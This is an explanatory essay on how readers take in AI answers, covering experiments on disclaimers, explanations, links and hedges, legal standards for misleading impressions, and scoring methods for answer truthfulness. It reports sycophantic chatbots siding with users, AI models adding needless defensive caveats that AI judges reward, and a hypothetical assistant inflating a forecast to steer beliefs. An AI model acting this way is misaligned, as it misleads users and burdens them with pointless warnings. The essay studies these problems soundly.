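| Version of the advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Without a stated answer | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

People followed bad advice less often with each of the three additions, though the drop for the disclaimer was only borderline significant. With highlighting or a missing answer, they also seem to have followed good advice less often, but these drops could be due to chance. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio.

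That result is encouraging, but it was the only significant one among 12 comparisons of the ratio across both tasks, so luck could easily explain it. People's final accuracy on the LSAT questions also didn't differ significantly between the plain advice and any other version.

None of the additions improved the ratio for the jars. If any movement towards the advice counts as following it, people who saw plain advice followed 91% of the good advice and 85% of the bad. Those who had to finish the calculation themselves followed 67% and 57%. They were less willing to use either kind of advice, perhaps because the calculation seemed like too much work. Under a stricter definition, which counted only people who adopted the advice almost completely, highlighting cut the use of good advice from 47% to 30%.

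The two tasks may have differed because a reminder to verify an answer doesn't help much when people have no way to do so. They can check a logical argument by rereading it, but they can't count chickpeas hidden behind other chickpeas.

The disclaimer added hardly any time. Highlighting slowed people down on both tasks, and the missing answer slowed them most. In the jar task, the missing answer nearly doubled the time they spent with the advice relative to their first attempt.

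People were also poor judges of their own decisions. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or ignored the advice than after they made the right choice. The disclaimer helped somewhat, since people who saw it and followed the AI gained less confidence from bad advice than from good.

These results may not apply to skimmers, because participants had to attempt the question before seeing the advice. The researchers acknowledge that this alone can make people less likely to over-rely on an AI. A traveller who asks about a refund usually hasn't tried to answer the question herself first. She has probably seen the same disclaimer under hundreds of other answers, whereas participants saw it four times. People often learn to ignore a warning that keeps appearing when nothing is wrong, an effect researchers call alarm fatigue.

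### What a warning says and where it appears

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested stronger wording on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with a version of GPT-4o instructed to take the user's side. Participants were assigned to see either no banner or one of three banners, which stayed above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest stated only that the chatbot was AI. A stronger one added that it might agree with users "even when you are wrong", and the strongest also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

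The mildest banner had no detectable effect. The stronger ones lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, so at least some people must have read them. But people who saw these warnings were about as sure they had been in the right as people who saw none, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

A small benefit is still possible, because the 95% confidence intervals for how right people felt include a drop of about 0.2 standard deviations, larger than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The experiment also can't show whether warnings help people tell good advice from bad, because the chatbot always took the user's side. But it is a good reason not to judge a warning by trust ratings alone, since trust fell with little sign that the AI's influence also fell.

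Ibrahim and colleagues varied the wording of the warning but not its place on the screen. Placement matters in practice because Google, for example, has kept its general health warning behind "Show more". Todkar (2026) tried to test the effect of placement in *The Transparency Trap*. In that study, 52 people read short paragraphs of advice about finance, medicine or AI, either with no disclaimer or with one in ordinary type at the end, in bold at the end, or in a banner at the top. After each paragraph, they rated how much the disclaimer had influenced their opinion, from 1 to 5.

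On average, people rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.23 for ordinary type at the end, 3.40 for bold type and 3.26 for the banner, and placement had no statistically significant effect. But people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12. They may have been thinking of disclaimers on earlier paragraphs, or they may have picked the middle of the scale because the question made no sense. Most of the score can't have come from the disclaimer on the screen, so we can learn very little about placement from the study.

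Todkar also suggests that people ignored banners on the AI paragraphs, where the average score was 3.11, but that is only 0.01 below the score with no disclaimer. One participant said that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in the information. If many readers react this way, a general disclaimer could make them trust a wrong answer more.

A better experiment would put the same warning in different places, check whether people could recall it, and count how many right and wrong answers they accepted.

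### Explanations

AI assistants usually explain their answers without being asked, and an explanation might help readers spot a mistake. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They gave 308 people eight factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them answers from an invented AI assistant. Each participant saw one right and one wrong answer of each of four kinds: with a one-paragraph explanation, with three links to sources, with both, and with neither.

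The table shows how often people agreed with Theta:

| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When answers had no additions, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of people got right in a pilot test, so the wrong answers sounded more plausible.

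People agreed more often with both right and wrong answers when an explanation was included. Links made them agree more often with right answers and less often with wrong ones. Adding an explanation to an answer with links undid most of the drop in agreement with wrong answers.

Which version is best depends on how often the assistant is right. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and participants' overall accuracy was 44.5% with no additions, 47.7% with an explanation, 52.6% with links and 51.5% with both. If Theta had been right 95% of the time and people had reacted the same way, accuracy would have been about 65% with no additions, 75% with an explanation, 71% with links and 77% with both. Explanations would then have looked better than links, because they would mostly have persuaded people to accept right answers. A developer whose assistant is rarely wrong could see good results from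 explanations that do nothing to help users catch the remaining mistakes.

An explanation that contradicts itself can help readers notice that an answer is wrong. For example, Theta claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only about half of them there. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People agreed with 69.7% of those answers, compared with 83.3% of the wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

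Kim and colleagues didn't create these contradictions on purpose, and they occurred in only three questions, so something else about those questions may explain part of the difference. Still, about 70% of people accepted the answer even when the text showed that it was wrong. Skimmers would probably do worse, because someone who reads only "Yes, more than two-thirds" never reaches the figures that contradict it.

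An explanation could argue against the answer as well as for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested this on difficult problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow the arguments but mostly couldn't solve the problems. Each judged whether eight AI answers were correct, and four were wrong.

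Each of five groups had 25 people. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four also saw an argument for it, arguments on both sides, the model's full reasoning text, or a summary of that text.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Argument for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |
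| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |

People who saw only the argument for the answer accepted more answers, both right and wrong, much as people who saw explanations did in Kim's experiment. People who saw arguments on both sides accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones than the group with no explanation.

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, but in their results, people who saw the full reasoning made correct judgements just as often. They also claim that reasoning texts and one-sided explanations increased false trust, which they define as the share of accepted answers that were wrong. But false trust was highest with no explanation, at 47.3%, and ranged from 40.9% to 43.9% with the various explanations. Each group made only about 200 judgements,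 so chance could easily produce accuracy gaps of several percentage points, and they report no significance tests for the main results.

Users may not choose the explanation that serves them best. Participants found the one-sided argument helpful for understanding the AI's answer in 83% of cases and the two-sided one in 72%. A skimmer who stops reading a two-sided explanation after the arguments in favour has, in effect, read a one-sided explanation.

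### Citations

Readers can use a link to check an answer, but they can also take it as a sign that somebody has already checked it. The benefit of links in Kim's experiment is a little surprising because people rarely opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, even though most were accurate and relevant.

When Theta was wrong and provided links, people who opened at least one got the question right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who opened none. When Theta was wrong and gave no links, people were right 19.5% of the time. Opening a source seems to have helped, though people chose for themselves whether to open one. Nearly two-thirds of those who did still agreed with Theta's wrong answer.

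People spent about 30 seconds longer on a question when a wrong answer had links but no explanation than when it had neither. Some wrote afterwards that they had found the answer conflicted with its sources and had trusted the sources. Others said that links made an answer more credible, or that they had disagreed with Theta because an answer had no links.

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, measured how reference links affect credibility by having 4,927 Americans rate Google's AI-written answers to nine searches about subjects such as inflation and vaccines. Some people saw the answers with links, and others saw the same text without them. Participants rated each answer on five seven-point scales, such as how accurate and how complete it seemed, and the researchers averaged the ratings into a trust score.

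Links raised trust by 0.09 points on the seven-point scale, a statistically significant but very small effect that was larger for people without a college degree. They also raised people's willingness to share the answer with a friend by 0.12 points.

For seven of the nine searches, the researchers also prepared a version of the answer in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Each person in the links group saw three of these versions. Trust was 0.02 points lower for the versions with a bad link, too small a difference to distinguish from zero.

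This is the experiment behind Aral's claim that links make people trust AI search more even when the links are wrong. The claim is true only in a narrow sense. Each altered answer had just one bad link and its text was unchanged, so a reader would have had to open that link to notice the problem. The result doesn't show how people would react if every link were broken or a source plainly contradicted the answer.

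Li and Aral also can't say how many people tried the links. People shown links clicked slightly more often, but the count includes every click on the page, even those on the rating scales. They also spent about six seconds longer per page, with most of the extra time on the first few pages. Because the experiment measured trust and not accuracy, it can't show whether the links misled anyone.

Both experiments make sense if links help readers who open them and also make the answer a little more credible to readers who don't. For the refund answer, a link to the company's terms could lead a careful traveller to the exclusion, while a skimmer might only feel more certain about the "yes".

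### Hedges and highlighted doubts

A hedge has a clear advantage over a link because readers don't have to open anything to read it. Even a skimmer will probably see it if it comes at the start of the answer.

In an earlier experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim and several of the same colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers opened with a first-person hedge like the one in the title, people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers. An impersonal hedge such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant.

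A hedge helps most when the model uses it selectively, because "I'm not sure" in front of every answer becomes another blanket warning. Steyvers and his colleagues found that readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence.

Highlighting can be more precise, since it marks particular statements. Li and Aral showed one group answers with orange highlights on statements that other web pages seemed to contradict. In some answers, they also highlighted supported statements in green. This group trusted the answers 0.16 points less than a group that saw plain answers. People trusted answers with only orange highlights 0.34 points less than those with both colours. People also spent about five seconds less on each page, so the colours may have encouraged them to skim.

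It is hard to say whether the lower trust was a good thing. Participants rated each answer as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether they doubted the orange statements and believed the green ones, or just became more suspicious of everything.

Readers may also not know what to do about a doubt once they have seen it. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, asked 12 people to mark anything that seemed uncertain in long AI answers. Some struggled to decide whether a passage was uncertain or how much of it to mark. Both very precise details and vague statements made people suspicious. The researchers then built a tool that ranks doubtful passages by how much they deserve attention, explains each doubt and suggests what to do about it. In a test with 18 people, the tool made checking more efficient and less demanding than simple confidence markers did. But these participants had been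 asked to check the text, and a skimmer might not open such a tool.

### When there are too many caveats

Caveats take up space and attention, so adding even a true one has a drawback. In the refund answer, the exclusion is already easy to miss among nine other sentences. It would be harder to find if the model also warned that policies can change, refund times vary, the website may be unavailable, and the traveller should read the full terms.

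In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (October 2026), Liao, Huang and colleagues asked AI models to rewrite 77 paragraphs from computer science papers and counted the caveats that had no basis in the text the model received. When GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, revised paragraphs about results so that they would hold up under peer review, it added about 1.3 such caveats per 100 words. The original paragraphs contained almost none.

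GPT-6 Astra added almost no such qualifications when the researchers asked it only to polish the writing, many when they asked for scientific accuracy, and the most when they told it to address a reviewer's likely concerns. A user who adds "make sure this is correct" to a question might therefore get more caveats as well as a better answer, although nobody tested this on ordinary chat questions.

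Some of the caution was justified. Two PhD students compared some of the rewrites with the full papers and judged most of the claims that GPT-6 Astra had withdrawn to be overstated or open to doubt. The added qualifications were less useful, typically because a careful reader already knew what they said. Of the 60 that the students checked, from three models, both judged 36 redundant, 16 warranted and only 3 wrong.

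Four other PhD students read GPT-6 Astra's polished and defensive versions of 20 paragraphs, but none saw both versions of the same paragraph. They rated the defensive versions harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 out of 7) and their authors less certain (3.38 against 4.35 out of 5). They found the main claim only slightly harder to identify and answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions.

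The experiment doesn't show that caveats hid the main claim from anyone. But it had only four expert readers, and its questions were too easy to reveal a difference, so it couldn't have shown much about comprehension. Someone who skims a long chat answer could easily miss the main point among caveats that a PhD student reading one paragraph can sort through.

Unlike the human readers, two AI models acting as peer reviewers gave the defensive versions higher scores. When the researchers removed only the unsupported qualifications, the overall scores fell by 0.82 points out of 10, though part of the drop may have come from other content lost in the cuts. A developer who uses AI judges like these to train an assistant could end up rewarding caveats that make answers harder for people to read.

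This can be consistent with the penalty for hedging that Fein and colleagues found in reward models, because a model can add narrow qualifications to every claim without ever writing that it might be wrong. An assistant trained with both kinds of judge could learn to write many small caveats but no plain statement of doubt.

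## Whether an answer should be judged by its whole text or by the impression it leaves

A fact-checker would find every sentence of the refund answer accurate, yet some travellers would read only part of it and lose the price of a ticket. Anyone scoring the answer for truthfulness must first decide what counts as its content. Under a whole-text standard, the content is all ten sentences, including the exclusion in the eighth. Under an impression standard, it is whatever people would believe after reading the answer in their usual way, which for many is just that the answer is "yes".

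### The case for judging the whole text

The whole-text standard makes the writer responsible for true statements and the reader responsible for reading them. The refund answer takes less than half a minute to read. If a traveller with her own money at stake stops after one sentence, it seems harsh to call the writer untruthful.

The whole-text standard is also easy to apply. Two people who check the answer against the company's terms should reach the same verdict, whereas a verdict based on readers' beliefs could change with the company's mix of customers. A developer can run the check before releasing a model and will know how to fix a failure.

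*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) argues for judging AI systems by the statements they make. It distinguishes honesty, which means saying what you believe, from truthfulness, which means not stating falsehoods. Whether a person has lied depends on what they believed and intended, and both are hard to establish for a language model. The paper therefore proposes that AI systems should avoid "negligent falsehoods", which are statements unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. An evaluator can apply this test without determining the system's motives.

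Evans and colleagues also worry that political interests could capture the institutions that judge AI truthfulness and use them for censorship. Judging answers by the impression they leave would probably increase this risk, because a biased evaluator could condemn an accurate answer by claiming that it gave the public the wrong idea.

The refund answer contains no negligent falsehoods, but a system can also be negligent about the impression its answer leaves. If it could feasibly have predicted that many readers would take "yes" to cover every fare, its failure seems much the same as stating a negligent falsehood.

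### The case for judging the impression

A person can lie without being believed, but deception requires that someone end up with a false belief. A deceiver can cause that belief with true sentences. James Mahon's entry on lying and deception in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* gives the traditional definition of deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief that you know or believe to be false.

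Researchers disagree about whether a definition of deception should require intent when it is applied to AI. Ward, Belardinelli and colleagues (2023) require intent in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* and define it mathematically. In *AI deception*, Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) ask only whether a system systematically produces false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 covers attempts to create false impressions, including through technically true statements and selective emphasis.

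The refund answer may not be deceptive under any of these definitions, since it could just be badly arranged. An impression standard is also based on what the reader believes, but the test is whether the writer could have foreseen the mistake, whatever the writer intended.

The philosopher Paul Grice explained how a true sentence can produce a false belief. In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), he argued that listeners expect speakers to be cooperative, which includes giving as much relevant information as the conversation requires. In his example, a passer-by tells a driver who has run out of petrol, "There is a garage round the corner." The driver will conclude that the garage is probably open, because otherwise the remark would be pointless. If the passer-by knows it is shut, he has misled the driver without saying anything false. Similarly, "Yes, within 14 days of purchase" implies that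 there is no other condition the traveller needs to know about.

Grice also noted that a speaker can cancel an implication. A driver who is told "There is a garage round the corner, but it's shut today" is not misled, because the correction comes almost at once. The traveller has to get through six other sentences to reach the correction in the refund answer. A defender of the whole-text standard could reply that the eighth sentence still cancels the implication, but if she stops reading before it, she will still believe what the answer implied.

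Another practical argument for judging an answer by the impression it leaves is that developers can prevent the mistake more easily than readers can. A developer can train a model to put exclusions near the top, whereas every traveller would have to read to the end of every answer. The company that runs the page can also record how many people press "Show more" and how far they scroll, so it is well placed to foresee what they will miss.

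### A headline and the article below it

An English libel case raised the same question in 1995. The makers of a computer game had put the faces of two actors from the Australian soap opera *Neighbours* onto pornographic pictures, and the News of the World, a Sunday tabloid, printed two of the pictures under the headline "Strewth! What's Harold up to with our Madge?" According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the accompanying article explained that the actors were the unwitting victims of the game's publishers. The actors sued anyway, arguing that the newspaper had suggested they posed for the pictures.

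The claim in *Charleston v News Group Newspapers Ltd* depended on people who looked only at the headline and photographs. The House of Lords, then the United Kingdom's highest court, rejected it, and Lord Bridge called a libel claim on that basis "quite unacceptable". According to The Independent's report of the case, libel law gives a publication a single meaning, the one a reasonable reader would take from the whole of it. Real readers understand an article in different ways, but a court doesn't divide them into groups and award damages for the group that misunderstood. If it did, a newspaper might have to pay damages for an accurate article because some people had read only part of it.

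*Charleston* makes more allowance for skimmers than this may suggest. Lord Nicholls accepted that people read newspapers selectively, and he warned that those who print defamatory headlines are "playing with fire". He thought an ordinary reader might not notice a correction far down an article, especially on a later page. Three years later, in *Mitchell v Faber and Faber Limited*, the Court of Appeal held that a judge should generally leave a jury to decide whether the context has removed the sting, and should rule that it has in only the clearest cases.

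English law therefore limits where a publisher can put the correction. An exclusion behind a "Show more" button is much like a correction on a later page, and a court that followed Lord Nicholls might decide that the exclusion came too late.

### Fine print and the net impression

The United States Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against misleading advertising, judges an advert by its net impression. This is what the whole advert, including its headline, pictures and small print, conveys to a reasonable consumer. In its *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983), the FTC warns that accurate text may not make up for a false headline, because reasonable consumers may glance only at the headline.

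Both the FTC and the House of Lords consider the whole publication. They differ mainly on how much of it a reasonable person reads. The reasonable reader in *Charleston* reads the article before deciding what it means, while the FTC's reasonable consumer may read only the large type.

Litton, which made microwave ovens, advertised a survey in which most independent service technicians recommended its brand. The small print disclosed that the survey covered only agencies authorised by Litton. The FTC held that this disclosure did not correct the impression the headline created.

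In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a group of companies had posted small cheques, usually for $3.50, to people and businesses. According to the small print, anyone who cashed a cheque was agreeing to pay for internet access. The companies billed about 225,000 customers, but fewer than 1% of them ever logged on. A federal appeals court treated this as strong evidence that most hadn't realised they were buying anything. The disclosures were accurate, so someone checking each statement individually would have found nothing wrong.

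The net-impression rule is based on the law's purpose of protecting buyers, so the FTC doesn't have to prove that a seller meant to mislead them. The seller chooses what to put in large type, knows people will look at the ad quickly, and makes money if they misunderstand it.

Libel law also protects the person an article describes, whereas advertising law protects the reader. A court that rules for the victim of a libel restricts what others may publish about her. The traveller with the non-flexible ticket is much more like a reader misled by an advertisement, which is a reason to judge the refund answer by the impression it leaves. The comparison isn't perfect, because the assistant's developer doesn't earn anything from the traveller's mistake.

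### German courts and Google's AI Overviews

German courts have begun to apply such principles to AI answers. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* describes a case from September 2025 in which plastic surgeons objected to an AI overview about penis enlargement. The overview described the operation as cutting off the internal part of the penis and moving it outward. The bullet points that followed said that surgeons loosen the ligaments holding the penis in place.

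The Frankfurt Regional Court read the overview as a whole, found it "ultimately not false" and refused to ban it, though the judges accepted that a false overview could be unlawful. This was a fairly easy case for the whole-text standard because the correction came soon after the alarming sentence.

Google lost a case in Munich the following year. A publishing house and its subsidiary complained about overviews that appeared in January 2026 when someone searched for the publisher's online shop together with the German word for "scam", a search that Google's autocomplete suggested. One overview began with "Yes" and stated that the business was known for dubious practices. The overviews linked it to other companies and accused it of luring customers into subscription traps and billing people for services such as business listings by citing phone calls that never took place. They cited a law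 firm's warning that was about a different business and did not mention the publishers.

The publishers complained to Google by email and then through its online form. Google asked for more information, and the case went to court. On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google to stop making most of the claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, for which German law gives search engines limited responsibility. The court instead treated the overview as Google's own statement because it had its own wording and structure, opened by confirming the user's suspicion, ended with advice on what to do, and contained accusations that appeared on none of the linked pages. It added that people can use the internet without AI Overviews, so the special protection for search engines didn't need to cover them.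 Vetrugno, in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood ordinary and this theory of liability the unusual part of the case.

The ruling depended only partly on how an ordinary user reads an overview. Under German law, a search engine adopts other people's content as its own if a reasonable average user would think it had taken responsibility for that content. Google argued that users could see from the links that the overview summarised other sites, and that they knew they had to check AI text. The court replied that users' ability to check a statement elsewhere doesn't usually excuse it. It cited earlier German rulings about people who read only a magazine's front page, and about short teasers on websites and apps. Under those rulings, a publisher is liable for a false statement in either place if the statement makes sense without further reading. The court thought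 the same applied to the AI Overview, which had given users no reason to doubt it.

But in this case the accusations continued through the overview's bullet points, so a person who read every word would have picked up more false beliefs than one who stopped at "Yes". The ruling protects readers who don't open the sources, but it doesn't decide what should happen when an overview starts with a misleading sentence and corrects it further down. The court's reasoning about front pages could extend to the visible part of a folded overview if that part makes sense by itself, but it did not have to consider this.

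Munich Regional Court I also limited speakers' responsibility for the impressions they leave. The publishers wanted a ban on the claim that they sold subscriptions and collected payments unethically, although that claim appeared in neither overview. The court refused because this was at most a judgement that readers might form for themselves. An implied claim is unlawful only if it is a factual claim that readers can't avoid inferring from the text. Otherwise, the court reasoned, speakers would have to anticipate and reject every possible conclusion.

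Security Management reports that Google announced an appeal against the German ruling on its AI Overviews and called the decision "not yet final". The Next Web's *A German court says Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* says the ruling is a preliminary injunction from a regional court, so other courts don't have to follow it. A court in Aachen later reached a similar result about Google's AI Mode, according to the lawyer Pfitzer (2026) in *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*. AI Mode had attributed another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor, and Google took no action when the doctor complained.

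Four days after the Munich ruling, LG Berlin II (2026), a regional court in Berlin, reached almost the opposite conclusion about the ordinary user. A perfume distributor had sued Google because its AI answers listed cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The court held that a normally informed and reasonably attentive user understands that the AI is only summarising search results, and doesn't expect Google to create content of its own. It based this partly on the links, which the Munich court had found insufficient.

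The Berlin case was about trademarks, so the courts were answering different legal questions and could both be right about the law. But they seem unlikely to both be right about what users understand, and neither judgment cites a survey or experiment on how people read AI Overviews.

### Careless readers

A common objection to judging an answer by the impression it leaves is that careless readers can misread any text. Someone will overlook the word "not", read only the last sentence, or remember something the answer never mentioned. A writer held responsible for all such mistakes would have to pad every answer with warnings or refuse to write it.

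The FTC addressed a version of this objection in 1963, in a case about Swim-Ezy, a swimming aid worn under a swimsuit. The advertising called it invisible, and the FTC did not think the seller was responsible for misleading anyone who took that literally. It observed that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but bakers can still use the name. The FTC's 1983 policy statement makes advertisers responsible for misleading reasonable consumers, or a significant minority of them, which excludes many odd misreadings.

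An impression standard for AI answers could likewise be based on what typical readers come to believe, which researchers can measure by testing people after they read. Advertising law already uses such evidence. In *Firestone v. FTC* (1973), about 15% of people surveyed thought an advert for "The Safe Tire" meant that all the company's tyres were free from defects. A federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if an advert misled even 10% or 15% of the buying public. The refund answer in the earlier example misled 20 of 100 travellers, so it would fail by that measure.

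The threshold should depend on the subject. Misleading 5% of readers may be tolerable when the answer is about a refund, but it is not when the answer is about what to do during a seizure. It also matters whether a better version was possible. If moving the exclusion to the top would cut the number of misled travellers from 20 to 2, the writer has little excuse. If every version tried misleads about 20, the fare rules are probably too confusing for a short answer.

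The judgment also depends on whose reading counts. When an advert is aimed at a particular group, such as people with a terminal illness, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. An assistant may know more about its reader than an advertiser does. If the traveller has mentioned that she holds a Saver ticket, an opening "yes" is much harder to excuse than it would be in an answer written for everyone.

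A standard that measures what readers believe need not encourage padding. If unnecessary warnings keep readers from noticing the main point, their beliefs will be less accurate and the answer will score worse. The whole-text standard does not penalize such warnings as long as they are true.

It would be dangerous to judge answers by the impression they leave instead of checking their statements. Suppose an assistant estimates a 60% chance of a storm, and its users tend to discount forecasts by a third. It could tell them 90% so that they would believe 60%, but that statement would contradict its own estimate. Anyone who took the forecast at face value would be misled, and users who found out would probably discount the next one even more. It therefore makes more sense to require true statements first, and then to hold the writer responsible for false beliefs that typical readers form and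 that a better arrangement would have prevented.

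## Scoring an answer by what is likely to be read

Researchers have good methods for checking whether the statements in an AI answer are true, but hardly any for predicting how many readers a true answer will mislead. Search engine researchers have worked on a related problem for years. Searchers rarely read everything on a page, so some scoring methods give less credit for information that comes late. With one change, these methods can estimate how many readers will end up with a false belief.

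### Short answers marked right or wrong

The simplest way to test whether a model gets facts right is to quiz it. In 2021, Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that can lead people and models to repeat common misconceptions. The best model they tested answered 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for humans. The test is now mainly of historical interest, partly because its questions have been online for years and newer models may have learned the answers in training.

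OpenAI released SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, three years later. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced it, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude both scored below 50%. Some of SimpleQA's reference answers were wrong, so *SimpleQA Verified* (2025) offers a cleaned-up set of 1,000 questions. Google reported a score of 72.1% on that set for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and it has released newer models since. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a similar quiz. Its questions are ones that many users had shown interest in and that were still difficult for models, and Wikipedia supports every answer.

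A reader can't skim an answer like "1995", so a true answer in a short-answer quiz almost always produces a true belief. This is less reliable for long answers, which readers can skim. The SimpleQA paper also leaves open whether a model that improves on short answers improves on long ones.

### The New York Times test of AI Overviews

In April 2026, The New York Times published the results of a test it had requested from Oumi, a start-up that offers tools for building AI models. Oumi's software searched Google for each SimpleQA question, pressed the button that expands the AI Overview, and had OpenAI's GPT-5 judge whether the text contained the right answer. Ortiz reports in *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* that the overviews were right 85% of the time in October 2025, when Google was using Gemini 2 for the hardest questions, and 91% in February 2026, after it switched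 to Gemini 3.

These figures cover only the answer to the question in the search box. If someone asked what year a battle took place, an overview that gave the right year and the wrong general would count as correct. It would also count as correct if the year came in the last line, behind "Show more", where many people would never see it.

Oumi also checked every statement in the overviews against the passages they cited, and found support for only 67% of the statements. 39% of overviews both answered the question correctly and had support for everything else they stated. The Decoder reports that as accuracy improved, the share of correct answers that the linked sources did not support rose from 37% with Gemini 2 to 56% with Gemini 3.

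Google told Ortiz that the study had "serious holes" because it used one AI to grade another, and because its benchmark was old, full of errors and unlike real searches. The errors probably don't matter much, since Oumi says Gemini models' scores on the original and cleaned-up questions are within about three percentage points of each other. The objection about real searches is stronger. OpenAI kept a question only if it had caused GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 to make something up, so the test is probably harder than ordinary searches.

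### Long answers split into claims

Most tests of long answers follow FActScore, a method that Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023. They had models write biographies, split each biography into statements containing a single fact, and checked each statement against Wikipedia. The score was the share of statements that Wikipedia supported, and ChatGPT got 58%. Researchers now usually have a language model split the answer and check the statements, often against web search results or the pages the answer cites.

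The largest recent example is the audit of AI Overviews by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery. Of the 98,020 claims they checked, 11.0% lacked support in the cited pages. The median overview did better, with 93% of its claims supported, and about 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims. In about 3% of overviews, fewer than half of the claims were supported.

The most common failure the audit found is "omission", where an overview makes a claim that none of its cited pages mentions. The term doesn't cover information that the overview itself leaves out, such as a vital warning.

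The 11.0% figure probably overstates how often overviews get things wrong. The auditors' crawler couldn't read social media posts or videos, and if those sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3%. Weather searches caused another problem because overviews took temperatures from live data, and the numbers had often changed by the time the crawler fetched the cited pages.

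The 89% support rate in this audit and the 67% in the newspaper's test don't contradict each other. Oumi compared claims with only the linked passages, page titles and addresses, whereas Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery used the full text of the cited pages. The questions were different too.

Software that splits an answer into claims can also miss facts. Two people checked its output by hand for 100 overviews and found that almost all of the extracted claims were sound, but that it had missed about one fact in six. If a missed fact is a condition, the score will be the same whether or not the overview stated it correctly.

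### Every claim counts the same

The auditors give the example of an overview about the 2026 National Football League draft, in which teams pick new players. The overview opens with the dates and the city. The software split the text into 13 claims, five of which each name one television channel or streaming option. A mistake about the dates in the opening sentence would lower the score by one thirteenth, as would a mistake about the ESPN app in the last line, although far more readers would see the first mistake.

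Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery did take position into account when they compared the credibility of websites. On a scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73 and the sites on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.61. But people look mostly at the top results. When the auditors gave each result half the weight of the one above it, and compared the two groups search by search, the comparison reversed, with ordinary results slightly ahead at 0.744 against 0.728. They didn't apply similar weights to the claims inside overviews.

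A score can easily give more weight to the sentences people are more likely to read. Suppose a ten-sentence answer gets 10 points if its first sentence is true, 9 if its second is, and so on down to 1 for the last, for a maximum of 55. The answer would score 82% if only its first sentence were false and 98% if only its last were. With equal weights, it would score 90% in both cases.

### Giving less credit for later text

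Search researchers have used more careful versions of this idea since at least 2011, when a Japanese research programme called NTCIR ran a contest for systems that replied to a search with one short text instead of a list of links. The organisers scored the replies with S-measure, which Sakai and Kato, in *One Click One Revisited* (2012), explain and extend. Assessors first list the pieces of information that a good reply should contain, and give each one a weight for importance. They then record how many characters into the reply each piece appears. The formula is:

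$$S = \frac{\sum_{m} w(m)\,\max(0,\ L-\text{offset}(m))}{\sum_{n} w(n)\,\max(0,\ L-\text{offset}^{*}(n))}$$

The top line adds up the values of the pieces in the reply, where *w* is a piece's weight and *offset* is its position. The bottom line does the same for an ideal reply, which has only the essential words, with the most important first. *L* is the patience parameter, the number of characters after which the reader stops reading. A piece's value falls steadily the closer it is to that point, and is zero beyond it. The contest set *L* to 500 characters, which take about a minute to read in Japanese.

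One query was for the three duties of a Japanese citizen. One system's reply gave them at characters 5, 10 and 15, while the ideal reply gave them at 2, 4 and 6. All three had the same weight, so with a patience of 500 characters the score was (495 + 490 + 485) / (498 + 496 + 494), or 0.988. With a patience of 50 characters, about six seconds of reading, the same reply would score (45 + 40 + 35) / (48 + 46 + 44), or 0.87.

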